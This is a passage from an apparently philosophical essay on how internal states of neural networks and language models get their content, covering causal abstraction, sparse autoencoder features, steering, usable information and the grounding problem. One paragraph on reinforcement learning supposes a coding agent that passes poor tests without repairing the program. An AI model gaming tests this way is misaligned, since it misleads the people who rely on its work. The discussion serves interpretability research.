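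The answer is less satisfying when nothing else reads the state. In the mismatched sorting machine, the producer gives +1 to squares, but the consumer, taken from another machine, sends +1 objects right. On Yetman's conditions, h1 still seems to represent shape, because it carries information about shape and controls a reliable response to it. But in its old machine, the consumer succeeded when +1 corresponded to light objects. If that history fixes the content, h1 now misrepresents every training object. Alternatively, h1 may have no content, since this producer and this consumer never adapted to each other. I don't expect either verdict to persuade Yetman, and I doubt that intuitions about maps can settle the question for a machine like this one.

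### Swapping states between two runs

The tests described so far examine one state at a time, but an explanation of how a network solves a problem usually involves several steps. Causal abstraction tests such an explanation as a whole. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, match parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, and check whether intervening on a part of the network has an effect that matches that of intervening on the corresponding variable.

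Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it adds the first two and then the third. The algorithm has three variables, namely the input (a, b, c), the subtotal S and the total T:

S = a + b

T = S + c

An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. For example, an algorithm might add three numbers by computing S, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third to get the total, T. With the input (1, 2, 5), S is 3 and T is 8. With the input (4, 3, 9), S is 7 and T is 16. If we run the algorithm on the first input but replace S with its value from the second, T becomes 7 + 5 = 12, which is not the correct total for either input.

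We then do the same to the network. We run it on (4, 3, 9), record the activations that we think carry the subtotal, and insert them while it runs on (1, 2, 5). If the output is 12, our hypothesis correctly predicted a fairly surprising result. If it is still 8, inserting the activations made no difference, and if it is 16, they probably carried the full total of 4 + 3 + 9 rather than the subtotal. An output of 12 doesn't show that the network had already added 4 and 3 at that point, because inserting activations that carried the two numbers separately would have had the same effect.

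The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every permitted intervention i on the network,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, "Run" gives the values of all the variables after an intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting values must give the same result as performing the translated intervention on the algorithm.

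*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this framework to explain how states in the middle of a network could get their content. Its example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the shapes match, another for whether the faces match, and a third that compares the two results.

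The variable for the faces meets all of Harding's criteria. It carries information about whether the faces match, and the algorithm needs that information to answer correctly. It can also misrepresent. If both faces are smiling and we set the variable to "different", the algorithm will give the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues suggest that whatever part of a network plays this variable's role inherits its content. In a small network they built by hand, a pair of units plays that role. One unit is positive if the first face has the larger input value and the other is positive if the second does, so both are 0 when the faces match.

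Trained networks rarely have a separate group of units for each variable in an algorithm. In one network that had learned the task, researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of units, but after rotating the space of activations they could match them to directions, which were then the vehicles. Such matches are informative only if there are limits on how contrived the translation between algorithm and network may be.

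The suggestion also takes the contents of the inputs and outputs for granted. Once we have decided that the inputs are about faces, we can use the algorithm to work out that a middle state is about whether the faces match, but we can't use it to decide whether the inputs are about faces or only about patterns of pixels. Similarly, in the greenhouse model, causal abstraction will give us middle states about weather reports or about the weather, depending on which we take the inputs to be about.

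Causal abstraction helps more in determining how general a content is. Suppose a child who succeeds with shapes and faces then sees shapes and arrows. If the child uses the algorithm, the child will succeed again as long as the arrows enter it in the right way. If the child fails, Geiger and colleagues would say that the middle state represents sameness only within some limited domain, or doesn't represent sameness at all. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used causal variables found inside language models to help predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in a different currency.

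Harding had earlier pointed out that interchange interventions assume the inserted state is accurate about the input it came from. If the network had mistakenly added 4 and 3 to make 8, inserting that state would give 13, and we might wrongly reject a correct account of how the network works. Using only inputs the network answers correctly makes this less likely, but it excludes the errors we may most want to explain.

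### Two kinds of label for a feature

A sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features, and researchers usually ask a language model to label them. Most labels are input-based, meaning they describe what the texts that activate a feature most strongly have in common. An output-based label instead describes how the feature affects the text produced by the network being studied. The two can easily differ. If a feature is active after an opening bracket and makes a closing bracket more likely, its input-based label would be "opening bracket" and its output-based label "closing bracket".

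*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared three ways of labelling single units and sparse autoencoder features in several language models. MaxAct uses the texts that activate a feature most. VocabProj uses the tokens that the feature's direction would favour if it were fed directly to the model's output stage. TokenChange uses the tokens whose scores change most when an experimenter amplifies the feature. The study tested how well each label predicted what activates the feature and how well it described the feature's effect on generated text. MaxAct usually did better on the first test but generally worse on the second. Combining all three gave the best results on both. VocabProj and TokenChange labels were often more abstract versions of the MaxAct labels, and sometimes the two kinds together suggested a meaning that neither gave alone.

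The difference matters for steering, in which an experimenter amplifies a feature to change what a model writes. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum activation. The model began to mention the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks that this feature and others like it appear to meet all four conditions for representing something. The demonstration shows that later layers respond suitably to the feature. But ten times the maximum is far outside the feature's usual range, so Harding's worry about activations unlike those the later layers normally receive applies here.

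Features with suitable input-based labels are often poor choices for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gave each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score measures how well they match the model's output when someone amplifies the feature. In tests on Google's Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores were significantly better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the intended concept. The tests covered only one family of models and amplified only one feature at a time.

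Later work supports the warning about choosing features by what activates them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a desired behaviour is not the best way to produce it. Other features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour often steered the network about as well.

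*From Input to Output* (2026) measures how often input-based and output-based labels differ. It describes DAFI, an automated agent that runs its own experiments on a feature, writes a label of each kind, and then explains how the two are connected. On a public set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma models, DAFI's input-based labels scored 13.1 percentage points higher than those of an earlier agent, and its output-based labels scored 38.9 points higher than TokenChange's. Among features with reliable labels of both kinds, the two labels were not equivalent in 70.7 percent of cases, though labels can fail to be equivalent merely because one is more abstract than the other.

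Input-based labels correspond fairly well to the contents that Neander's producer-based theory assigns, since both concern what the state responds to, though Neander would add that the producer must have the function of responding to it. An output-based label describes what the consumer does, so it doesn't correspond in the same way to the content that consumer semantics assigns, which is what has to be the case for the consumer's behavior to succeed. For h1 in the sorting machine, the input-based label would be "square", the output-based label would be "send left", and the content according to consumer semantics is "heavy". An output-based label is closer to an imperative content. To get a descriptive content from it, we also need to know when sending an object left counted as a success in training.

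## Information a network carries but does not use

The sorting machine's other hidden unit, h2, would get the input-based label "red" but no output-based label, because the machine multiplies h2's value by zero. On consumer semantics, h2 has no content, since registering colour never helped anything downstream do its job. A practical-ability account is harder to apply, because h2 would make it easy to retrain the machine to sort by colour, and one might say that h2 therefore already enables the machine to do something.

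### Four aspects and three levels

Baker and colleagues distinguish four things that researchers may have in mind when they call an internal state a representation:

- Information: the state depends statistically on something in the world.
- Usefulness: the information bears on the system's tasks or goals.
- Usable format: other parts of the system could process the information in the form it takes.
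- Actual use: the state affects what happens downstream.

The signals that leave the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple decoder could read it. By contrast, the information about colour in h2 is very easy to read but irrelevant to sorting by weight. A state can even affect the output without being useful. If training began with a weight of 1 on h2, colour influenced the machine's output at first, but it only added to the error.

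Baker and colleagues then sort accounts of representation into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must also be useful, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, the system must use the state. So h2 represents colour at Level 1, and at Level 2 if a usable format is enough, but not at Level 3.

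Baker and colleagues don't regard the higher levels as better, because the level needed depends on the project. An engineer who wants to fine-tune a network for a new task needs to know only that the network carries the right information in a usable format, whatever it did with that information before. Someone who wants to explain a particular mistake needs to find the states that caused it. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representation and at which level they published. In this small, informal poll, nobody said they published at a higher level than the one at which they thought about representation.

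A network may carry information that is irrelevant to its task and still use it. Baker and colleagues give the example of an image classifier trained only to name categories of object. An object's category doesn't depend on its pose, yet according to one hypothesis a linear probe can read pose from the middle layers, though not from the input or the output. The network may carry this information in a usable form without using it. Or the middle layers may be separating pose from category so that later layers can discard pose, in which case pose matters to how the network classifies objects. A probe can't distinguish these possibilities. Baker and colleagues report that experiments have shown that some information researchers can decode from brains has no causal effect.

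### The argument from unexploited content

*Representation and unexploited content* (2006), by Robert Cummins and his co-authors, uses such cases to object to teleosemantics. It defines unexploited content as content that a representation has but that the system containing it cannot currently exploit. For example, a rat might have an internal map of a maze that it uses only to retrace routes it has already run, and later learn to use the same map to find shortcuts. It is natural to say that the map represented the distances between places all along and that the rat has now learned to use this part of its content.

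We can spell out the argument like this:

1. Cognitive science explains some learning by saying that a system comes to exploit content that its representations already had.
2. Such an explanation can be right only if the representations had that content before the system could exploit it.
3. According to teleosemantics, a representation has a content only because of how some consumer uses it or has used it.
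4. Before the learning, no consumer had used the representation in a way that would give it that content.
5. So teleosemantics implies that the representation did not yet have it.
6. So teleosemantics can't support these explanations.

The conclusion would cover every version of teleosemantics, since premise 3 doesn't depend on the details that divide its defenders.

Consumer semantics allows a system to represent a content it cannot currently exploit, as the frog with the useless tongue showed. The rat's ancestors may have used their maps to find shortcuts, and this may be why rats have a mechanism that builds maps. If so, premise 4 is false, and this rat's map represents distances before the rat has used them. The argument therefore works only for a content that nothing in the system's history has exploited.

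A consumer theorist can also appeal to the mapping rule, which gives content even to a bee dance that no bee has performed. If the rat has used some of the distances on its map, the same rule gives content to the rest. This reply works when the new use extends an old one, but not when the system starts to use a kind of information it has never used before.

For those cases, the consumer theorist has to deny premise 1. The links in the rat's map matched the distances in the maze before the rat used them for shortcuts, and this match is enough to explain why the rat could learn so quickly, without assuming that the map already had content. Cummins could then ask why we need content to explain what the rat does afterwards. The consumer theorist's best answer is that we need it to explain mistakes. Suppose one link is too short. This causes no problems while the rat only retraces old routes,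 but it sends the rat the long way round once it starts taking shortcuts.

Cummins could still insist that the map was wrong from the start and that the shortcut only exposed the error. To settle that, we would need to know what made it a map of distances in the maze rather than of anything else with the same structure. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, credits Cummins with working out how isomorphism, or sameness of structure, might constitute content, but objects that isomorphism is an extremely undemanding condition. With a suitable pairing, the rat's map would match countless other things. Theorists who base representation on resemblance often add a condition about use for this reason or a similar one. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, argue that an internal structure can represent part of the world by resembling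 it, as a map does. But they also require that the system exploit the resemblance to guide its actions, that it be able to use the structure offline, as when a rat plans a route before setting out, and that it be able to detect when the structure and the world fail to match. They offer these conditions as sufficient for representing, which leaves room for other kinds of representation, but their account doesn't give a structure any content that the system doesn't exploit.

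In the most persuasive examples of unexploited content, the content may come from other people's use. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language by its sound alone. Until this person learns what the phrase means, storing it has hardly any effect on how they deal with speakers of the language. Baker and colleagues use the case to show that Level 3 leaves out states that matter for learning but don't yet guide behaviour. A consumer theorist can agree that the phrase had a meaning all along, because speakers of the language were using it, but nobody else was using the rat's map or h2.

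### Putting h2 to work

Suppose the sorting machine must now send red objects left, whatever their shape. The engineers set the desired output to 3 for red objects and −3 for blue ones, and freeze every weight except b, the weight on h2. If the four types of object are equally common, the average squared error is

4 + (b − 3)²

The slope of the loss at b = 0 is −6, so gradient descent raises b until it settles at 3. The output is now 2·h1 + 3·h2. This gives 5 for a red square, 1 for a red circle, −1 for a blue square and −5 for a blue circle, so colour determines the bin.

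The same weights still produce h2, and it takes the same value for each object as before. It also made the training possible, since b would have stayed at 0 if h2 had been 0 for every object. This is the pattern in premise 1, in which a system learns to exploit something that was already there.

But here the correlation between h2 and colour fully explains the learning. Adding that h2 already meant "red" would not improve our predictions of how b would change, and we would have to explain why it meant "red" rather than something else the engineers might have used. If all the red objects had come from one supplier, the same training would have taught the machine to sort by supplier. Cummins and his co-authors might not accept h2 as a test case, since they suspect that people have overlooked unexploited content partly by confusing representation with indication, and a unit that merely varies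 with colour looks more like an indicator than a map. Their argument is stronger for richly structured states, though the consumer theorist's replies apply to those as well.

The theories also disagree about when h2 starts to represent colour. When b reaches 1, the average error has fallen from 13 to 8 because h2 matches colour, so a consumer theorist could say that h2 has begun to acquire its function. But each object still goes into the same bin as before until b passes 2, so someone who ties content to the ability to sort by colour would say that h2 doesn't represent colour until then. Baker and colleagues allow for both answers at Level 3, where using a state can mean letting it influence either outward behaviour or another part of the system.

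### Usable by whom?

Whether information is in a usable format depends on who or what is trying to read it. An encrypted message carries full information about the plans it describes, but this is of no help to a spy who can't break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Let V be a class of readers. Each reader f in the class looks at x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that X leaves about Y, for this class, is the lowest average loss that any of its readers can achieve or approach:

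H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

The usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers the loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

∅ means the reader receives no input. The definition also requires that readers be able to ignore X, so access to X can never make the class V do worse. If V contains every possible reader, the measure equals ordinary mutual information.

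Suppose two random bits, x₁ and x₂, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The target is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A reader who sees neither bit can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. An unrestricted reader who sees both bits can predict the target with certainty, for a loss of 0, so the usable information is 1 bit.

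A linear reader computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + k, and gives the answer 1 a higher probability when the score is higher, with a score of 0 corresponding to 1/2. The answer is 1 for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The scores in each pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2k. Compared with scoring every input 0, any reduction in loss on the first pair therefore comes with at least as large an increase on the second. The reader's lowest possible loss is still 1 bit, so the usable information is 0.

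Small changes to the class of readers can change how much information they get. Suppose a reader may draw one straight line between the four inputs and choose a probability for each side. It can separate (0, 0), where the answer is certainly 0, and give the answer 1 a probability of 2/3 everywhere else, which gets it about 0.31 bits. "Linearly decodable" is therefore imprecise unless we specify what the reader may do with the result. The obstacle that the linear reader faces also kept the first linear probes on Othello-GPT from reading the colours of the discs reliably.

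Usable information differs from mutual information in two other ways. First, computation can create it. No layer of a network can carry more information about a picture than the pixels do, but a later layer can make that information much easier to read, as decrypting a message does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that a highly nonlinear encoding may carry a lot of information in total but very little that a given reader can use. Second, usable information is directional, so Y can be easy to predict from X even when X is hard to predict from Y. This asymmetry is of limited help to a theory of representation because it depends only on which prediction is harder. In the sorting machine, we can predict h1 from shape as easily as shape from h1.

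The measure doesn't tell us which class of readers to choose. For the original sorting machine, with weights of 2 and 0, three choices give three different results:

| What reads the hidden units | Bits about shape | Bits about colour | Bits about whether the object is a red square or a blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's output unit as it is | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A linear reader with adjustable weights | 1 | 1 | 0 |
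| An unrestricted reader | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row describes what the network can do now, and the middle row describes what it could learn to do if engineers retrained only its output weights. A researcher with a powerful probe is close to the situation in the last row, and can find any information that the network hasn't destroyed.

Neuroscientists often restrict themselves to linear decoders because they want to know what information the brain itself could decode. Baker and colleagues point out that this restriction may be too strict, since single neurons can perform nonlinear operations, but also too generous, since a neuron usually receives signals from only a few of the cells that a decoder draws on. They also note that a person's retina could count, for that person, as representing which object is in view, because the person's brain contains the right decoder, but not for an eavesdropper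 without one. On this view, the network's own capacities should count when we ask what a state does for the network, while the researcher's capacities matter when we ask what someone could build with the information.

For networks, the choice is then whether to hold the weights fixed. A consumer theorist should, since the consumer is whatever actually reads the state. The choice is harder for an ability theorist, because we sometimes credit people with an ability that they would need a little practice to show. But nearly everything in the middle row is something the machine could learn and can't yet do, and counting that as an ability would be like saying that a person who could learn Finnish in a year can already speak it. It seems better to say that h2 gives the machine the ability to learn to sort by colour, which is a different ability from sorting by colour.

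Even the first row doesn't amount to a theory of content, because in training the machine's output carried one usable bit about weight as well as one about shape. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* also describes a conditional version of the measure, which counts only what a state adds for a reader who already knows something else. In the training examples, h1 adds nothing about weight for a reader who knows the shape and nothing about shape for a reader who knows the weight, so the conditional version doesn't favour either content.

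### Recognising, answering and reporting

The same questions arise about facts that a language model seems to have stored but doesn't state. Suppose a model always gives the wrong birthplace for a certain composer. Researchers train a probe on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones, using questions about other people. They then test the probe on several possible birthplaces for the composer, and it ranks the right one first. The composer wasn't in the probe's training data, so if the probe does this for many people whose birthplaces the model gets wrong, the information must come from the model.

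The probe's success would show that the probe can use the information, but not that the model can, unless some reasonable prompt brings out the right answer. Nor would it show that the activations represent the answer as true, because the probe might be responding to how often the composer's name and the city occur together in the training text. The probe's task is also easier, since it only has to pick the right city from a list, while the model has to produce the name unaided. People often recognise a name that they could not recall, and we say that they have one ability and lack the other. An ability theorist can say the same of the model, except that here the recognising takes the probe as well as the model. A consumer theorist would ask whether anything downstream has ever relied on the state that the probe reads. If so, the state may have a content that does not affect the model's answer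 on this occasion.

A state can also guide what a model does even if the model can't report it. In the greenhouse system, R might make the model close the roof without affecting its answers to questions about what it has read. To test whether R can affect those answers, an experimenter could strengthen R while the model reads a report that doesn't mention the weather, and then ask what the report was about. If the model now mentions rain, R is available to whatever produces its answers. Asking the model after it has read about rain would be a weaker test, because it could answer by looking back at the text.

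Baker and colleagues treat this kind of availability as one form of usability. It comes in degrees, since a state may be available to some parts of a system and not others. Most ability-based accounts give reporting no special status among these uses. A model could correctly report that R concerns rain even if R did nothing to close the roof. The model would then be like Evans's hearer who merely works out where a sound is, and its report would not give R the kind of content Evans had in mind.

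## Why one internal state can be given several contents

Suppose a language model has a direction, P, in its middle layers that is active whenever the word "Paris" appears in the input, and later layers rely on it. P might represent the word, the contexts in which people tend to write it, or the city. In almost every text, the word appears in those contexts and refers to the city, so we can't tell which of the three P represents just by showing that the model uses it.

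We may also have identified the wrong vehicle. Another method might have divided the same activations into one direction for capitals and another for French things, with none for Paris.

### The argument that it is all about text

The case for giving P a content about text runs roughly as follows:

1. A state's content depends on how the state contributes to the system's success.
2. A model trained only on text succeeds when it produces the right text.
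3. A match between its states and patterns in text is enough to explain that success.
4. So the contents of its states concern text.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated a similar conclusion with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It replies sensibly about coconuts, but it has never come across one and seems unable to represent one. Williams points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that this intuition is strongest if we assume that only causal or informational links to coconuts could make a state about them. The numbered argument doesn't need that assumption, so it is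 the better one to answer.

### What training rewards

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of how a network's states could be about the world independently of anyone's interpretation. The name adapts Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" of 1990. Harnad illustrated his problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each entry leads only to more symbols.

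Their main reply is to premise 2. They accept that a language model's immediate function is to predict tokens, but argue that it can perform further functions by doing so. Suppose judges compare two answers to "Where is the Louvre?", and engineers adjust the model to make the preferred answer more probable and the other less so. The judges prefer "Paris" to "Lyon" because the Louvre is in Paris. If P helped produce the preferred answer, the Louvre's location helps explain why training kept P's role.

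A sceptic can say that training responds only to the judges' approval, as it did when people judged the greenhouse system by the weather report alone. The comparison with the frog supports the sceptic. Light at the frog's eye doesn't feed the frog, so consumer semantics allows us to say that the frog's state represents food rather than light. But a judge's approval reinforces an answer whether or not it is true, so approval seems to have the role that food has for the frog. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that engineers chose these judges and instructions in order to get true answers, and would replace judges who kept making mistakes. That reply seems fair, but it makes P's content depend on what the engineers were trying to achieve.

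They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes give states contents about the world. The same fact can be described in many ways. If texts mention the capital of each of 200 countries in 50 ways, a model could memorise 10,000 sentences, or it could store 200 pairs and 50 sentence patterns. The second method needs far fewer weights, so training should favour states that keep track of whatever the sentences have in common. This is a good reason to expect shared states, but the 200 pairs could equally well be pairs of words, such as "France" and "Paris", as pairs of countries and cities.

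Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, whose states for the squares of the board affect which moves it predicts. They admit that games are a special case because their rules are fixed and explicit. A list of legal Othello moves also determines what is on the board, so it can't be wrong about the board, whereas a model trained to predict a text about Poland is rewarded for repeating any mistakes in the text.

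On this view, two models with identical weights could differ in content because their training histories differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine one model trained through pretraining and human feedback, and another that by extraordinary luck reaches exactly the same weights through pretraining alone. They say that any states that owed their content to the feedback in the first model would lack that content in the second. If so, examining P alone could not show whether it was about the city.

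### A map of places or a map of words

Williams approaches the problem through structural correspondence, a map-like match between internal states and the world. Shea counts this match among exploitable relations. There is plenty of evidence for such correspondences. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in several language models with a standard three-dimensional map of perceived colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activations.

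A correspondence of this kind doesn't show that a model represents colours or places. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that partly reflect how those colours look, so the statistics of colour words also match the colours. A model might rely only on the match between its states and these statistics, in which case the match between its states and the colours would be a side effect. Williams therefore requires that the model exploit the correspondence, and he divides this requirement into two conditions.

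The first is causal sensitivity, which requires the relations among the internal states to affect later processing. Neurons probably differ slightly in hue, and some pattern in their hues may match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to that pattern. Language models seem to respond to some relations among their states. Merullo and colleagues found that when a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a list of numbers to the activations, which turns a state that would produce "Poland" into one that produces "Warsaw". Adding the same list while the model processed other countries often made it more likely to output their capitals, such as Beijing for China. The addition had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

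Williams's other condition, success relevance, requires that the model's success depend on how well its states match the structure in question. This again raises the question of what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses the model's training to decide which task it has.

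But a model whose task is to predict text might still represent places as a step towards predicting it, which is an objection to premise 3. To test this, Williams suggests adjusting the model's activations so that the relations between countries and cities match the real capitals more closely, then adjusting them instead to match how often the names occur together, and seeing which change helps the model more. The two adjustments would differ for Australia, which many texts mention together with Sydney, although its capital is Canberra. "Helps" must mean that the model predicts text better if it has only been through pretraining, but should mean that more of its answers are true if it was trained on human judgements of truth.

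No one seems to have run this experiment in full. Chen and colleagues came close in 2023, when they pushed a model's activations for a city away from those that a probe associated with its true location. The model's answers about which country the city was in became much less accurate. But Williams objects that they scored the answers by whether they were true, although the model had only learned to predict text, and that they didn't test the rival match between the activations and word statistics.

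Even a complete experiment would leave some ambiguity about whether the state represents text or the world. It could rule out that the state represents how often two names occur together, but not that it represents a subtler statistic, such as which name usually follows "the capital of Australia is". That statistic agrees with the facts unless most writers are wrong, and in that case a model trained on their texts has little other evidence of the facts. For pretraining, then, a consumer condition narrows the choice between text and world but does not quite settle it.

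### Learning from the results of actions

Giving a model a body doesn't settle which content its states have either. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request into steps and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot adds nothing to what the model's states are about. They think models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA are different, because engineers trained them further to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. This training favours states that carry information about the objects the robot has to handle.

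Those two models, however, learned largely from recordings of successful movements, so their training is more like imitation than learning from results. Reinforcement learning on actual outcomes is a clearer case. Suppose an agent edits a faulty program and receives a reward if the program then passes a set of tests. Let F be a state that usually occurs when a certain line contains an error. If F occurs when the line is fine, the agent changes the wrong line and the tests fail, even if the edit would look natural to other programmers. Premise 2 is false of this agent because its success depends on how the program behaves, and a match between F and what people tend to write doesn't explain that success.

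A narrower ambiguity remains, because F might represent that the line contains an error or that changing the line will make the tests pass. The second can be true without the first if the tests are poor and the agent can pass them without repairing anything. Training on results replaces the question of whether F represents text or the world with the question of whether it represents the reward or what the reward was meant to measure. The frog's food is easier to identify because nobody designed hunger as a test of something else.

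### Features in untrained networks

The discussion so far has taken P for granted. Researchers often find directions like P with sparse autoencoders, and they tend to trust a feature if someone can describe what activates it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such descriptions show that a network has learned anything.

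They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they used a trained model in which each occurrence of a token, such as "Paris", received new random numbers. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, based on the texts that activated them. A language model then used each description to judge whether words marked in other examples activated the feature.

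In many settings, random networks scored similarly to trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between random and trained networks was wider for small models. Even with random weights, "Paris" produces much the same pattern each time, so a feature can respond to the word in a network that has learned nothing. However, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models than in random ones, where they responded mostly to one or a few.

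A consumer condition deals with this case well. The later layers of a random network have never adapted to anything, and the network can't do anything useful with "Paris", so none of its features has content on consumer semantics or on practical-ability accounts. The condition also explains why the scores couldn't detect the difference, since they measured only what activates a feature. But in a trained model, a feature may respond to "Paris" partly because of training and partly because any network would have preserved differences between words. To separate the two, researchers have to look at what the later layers do with the feature.

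Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point out that the method may have described the random networks correctly. Heap and colleagues themselves suggest that a random network performs a simple computation that preserves or amplifies structure already present in its input. They recommend treating the usual scores as useful but insufficient and routinely comparing them with scores from random networks, but they don't conclude that the features of trained models are illusions.

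### Different features from the same network

The features also depend on chance in the autoencoder's own training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across different starting weights.

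Suppose one direction in a model's activation space corresponds to capitals and another to things French, and the activations for "Paris" are the sum of the two. An autoencoder could encode these activations as "capital" plus "French", or as a single "Paris" feature whose direction is halfway between those two. Both encodings reproduce the activations exactly. The second needs only one active feature for this word but adds a feature to the autoencoder's set.

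A low match, such as the 30 percent figure for Llama, may partly reflect how long the autoencoders trained and how large they were. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) counts two features as matching if the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.9 (an angle of less than about 26 degrees). In one layer of the model it examined, the overlap between autoencoders with different starting points rose with training and reached 19.8 percent after about 200 million activations. Smaller autoencoders, with 2,048 features instead of 16,384, reached 30.7 percent after about half as many activations.

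A consumer condition, which requires a vehicle to make a difference to its consumer, removes some of this ambiguity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained autoencoder. The features that reappeared carried most of the information relevant to the model's predictions. The others had little effect on those predictions and mostly responded to rare, superficial details of the text, so many of the unstable features don't meet the condition.

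Some ambiguity remains even among features that matter. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features tend to lie in regions of the activation space that reappear across autoencoders, even though the individual directions don't. One autoencoder might describe a plane by lines running north and east, and another by lines running north-east and north-west. If later layers read the whole plane, we can't use their behaviour to choose between the pairs. In that case, the plane may be the vehicle, and the directions only our way of describing it.

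If the consumer responds to less than the whole plane, it may pick out a direction that nobody would have chosen. After the toy sorting machine has learned to sort by colour, its output is 2·h1 + 3·h2, so the output unit responds only to this mixture of shape and colour. On the producer's side, shape and colour arrive separately, and h1 and h2 are the obvious vehicles. A theorist who identifies vehicles by the consumer alone will find one vehicle with a mixed content, while a theorist who considers both producer and consumer may find two.

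Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Defenders of the method can accept this and still try to improve the method. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several autoencoders to build a more stable set of features that accounted for the activations about as well. But stability alone doesn't make a feature a vehicle of content, since a direction could appear every time and still, like h2 originally, affect nothing.

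### An algorithm for every network

Causal abstraction seems better suited to finding the real vehicles because it tests a whole explanation by swapping states between runs. But the test depends on how we translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and a clever enough translation can make the wrong algorithm pass the test.

The original sorting machine shows how. Its output is 2·h1, where h1 copies the shape s and h2 copies the colour c. Now consider a strange account of how it works. The machine first determines whether shape and colour "match", m, which is +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the others, and then uses the colour to recover the shape:

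m = s·c

s = m·c

We read m off the machine as h1·h2 and colour, c, as h2. We translate back by setting h2 to c and h1 to m·h2. If we run the machine on a red square, m and c are both +1. When we then change c to −1, its value for blue objects, the strange algorithm gives s = −1 and sends the object right. Translating back sets both h2 and h1 to −1, so the machine also sends the object right. Every other swap agrees as well. The output unit ignores h2, but colour appears to help decide the bin because our translation changes h1 whenever we change the colour.

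Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible for almost any network. If the translation may take any reversible form, then every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given a few further assumptions. The main ones are that each input produces a distinct pattern in every layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some pattern that leads to it. A sufficiently complicated translation can identify the input from the pattern, work out what the algorithm would do, and substitute a pattern that leads to the right answer. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, and that the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

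Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could find such translations in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm for this task checks the order in which the names recur, then picks the other person. A translation's score was the share of swaps after which the network gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. Complex non-linear translations scored 100 percent on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. They scored over 80 percent on a small random network for a different task, comparing two pairs of items.

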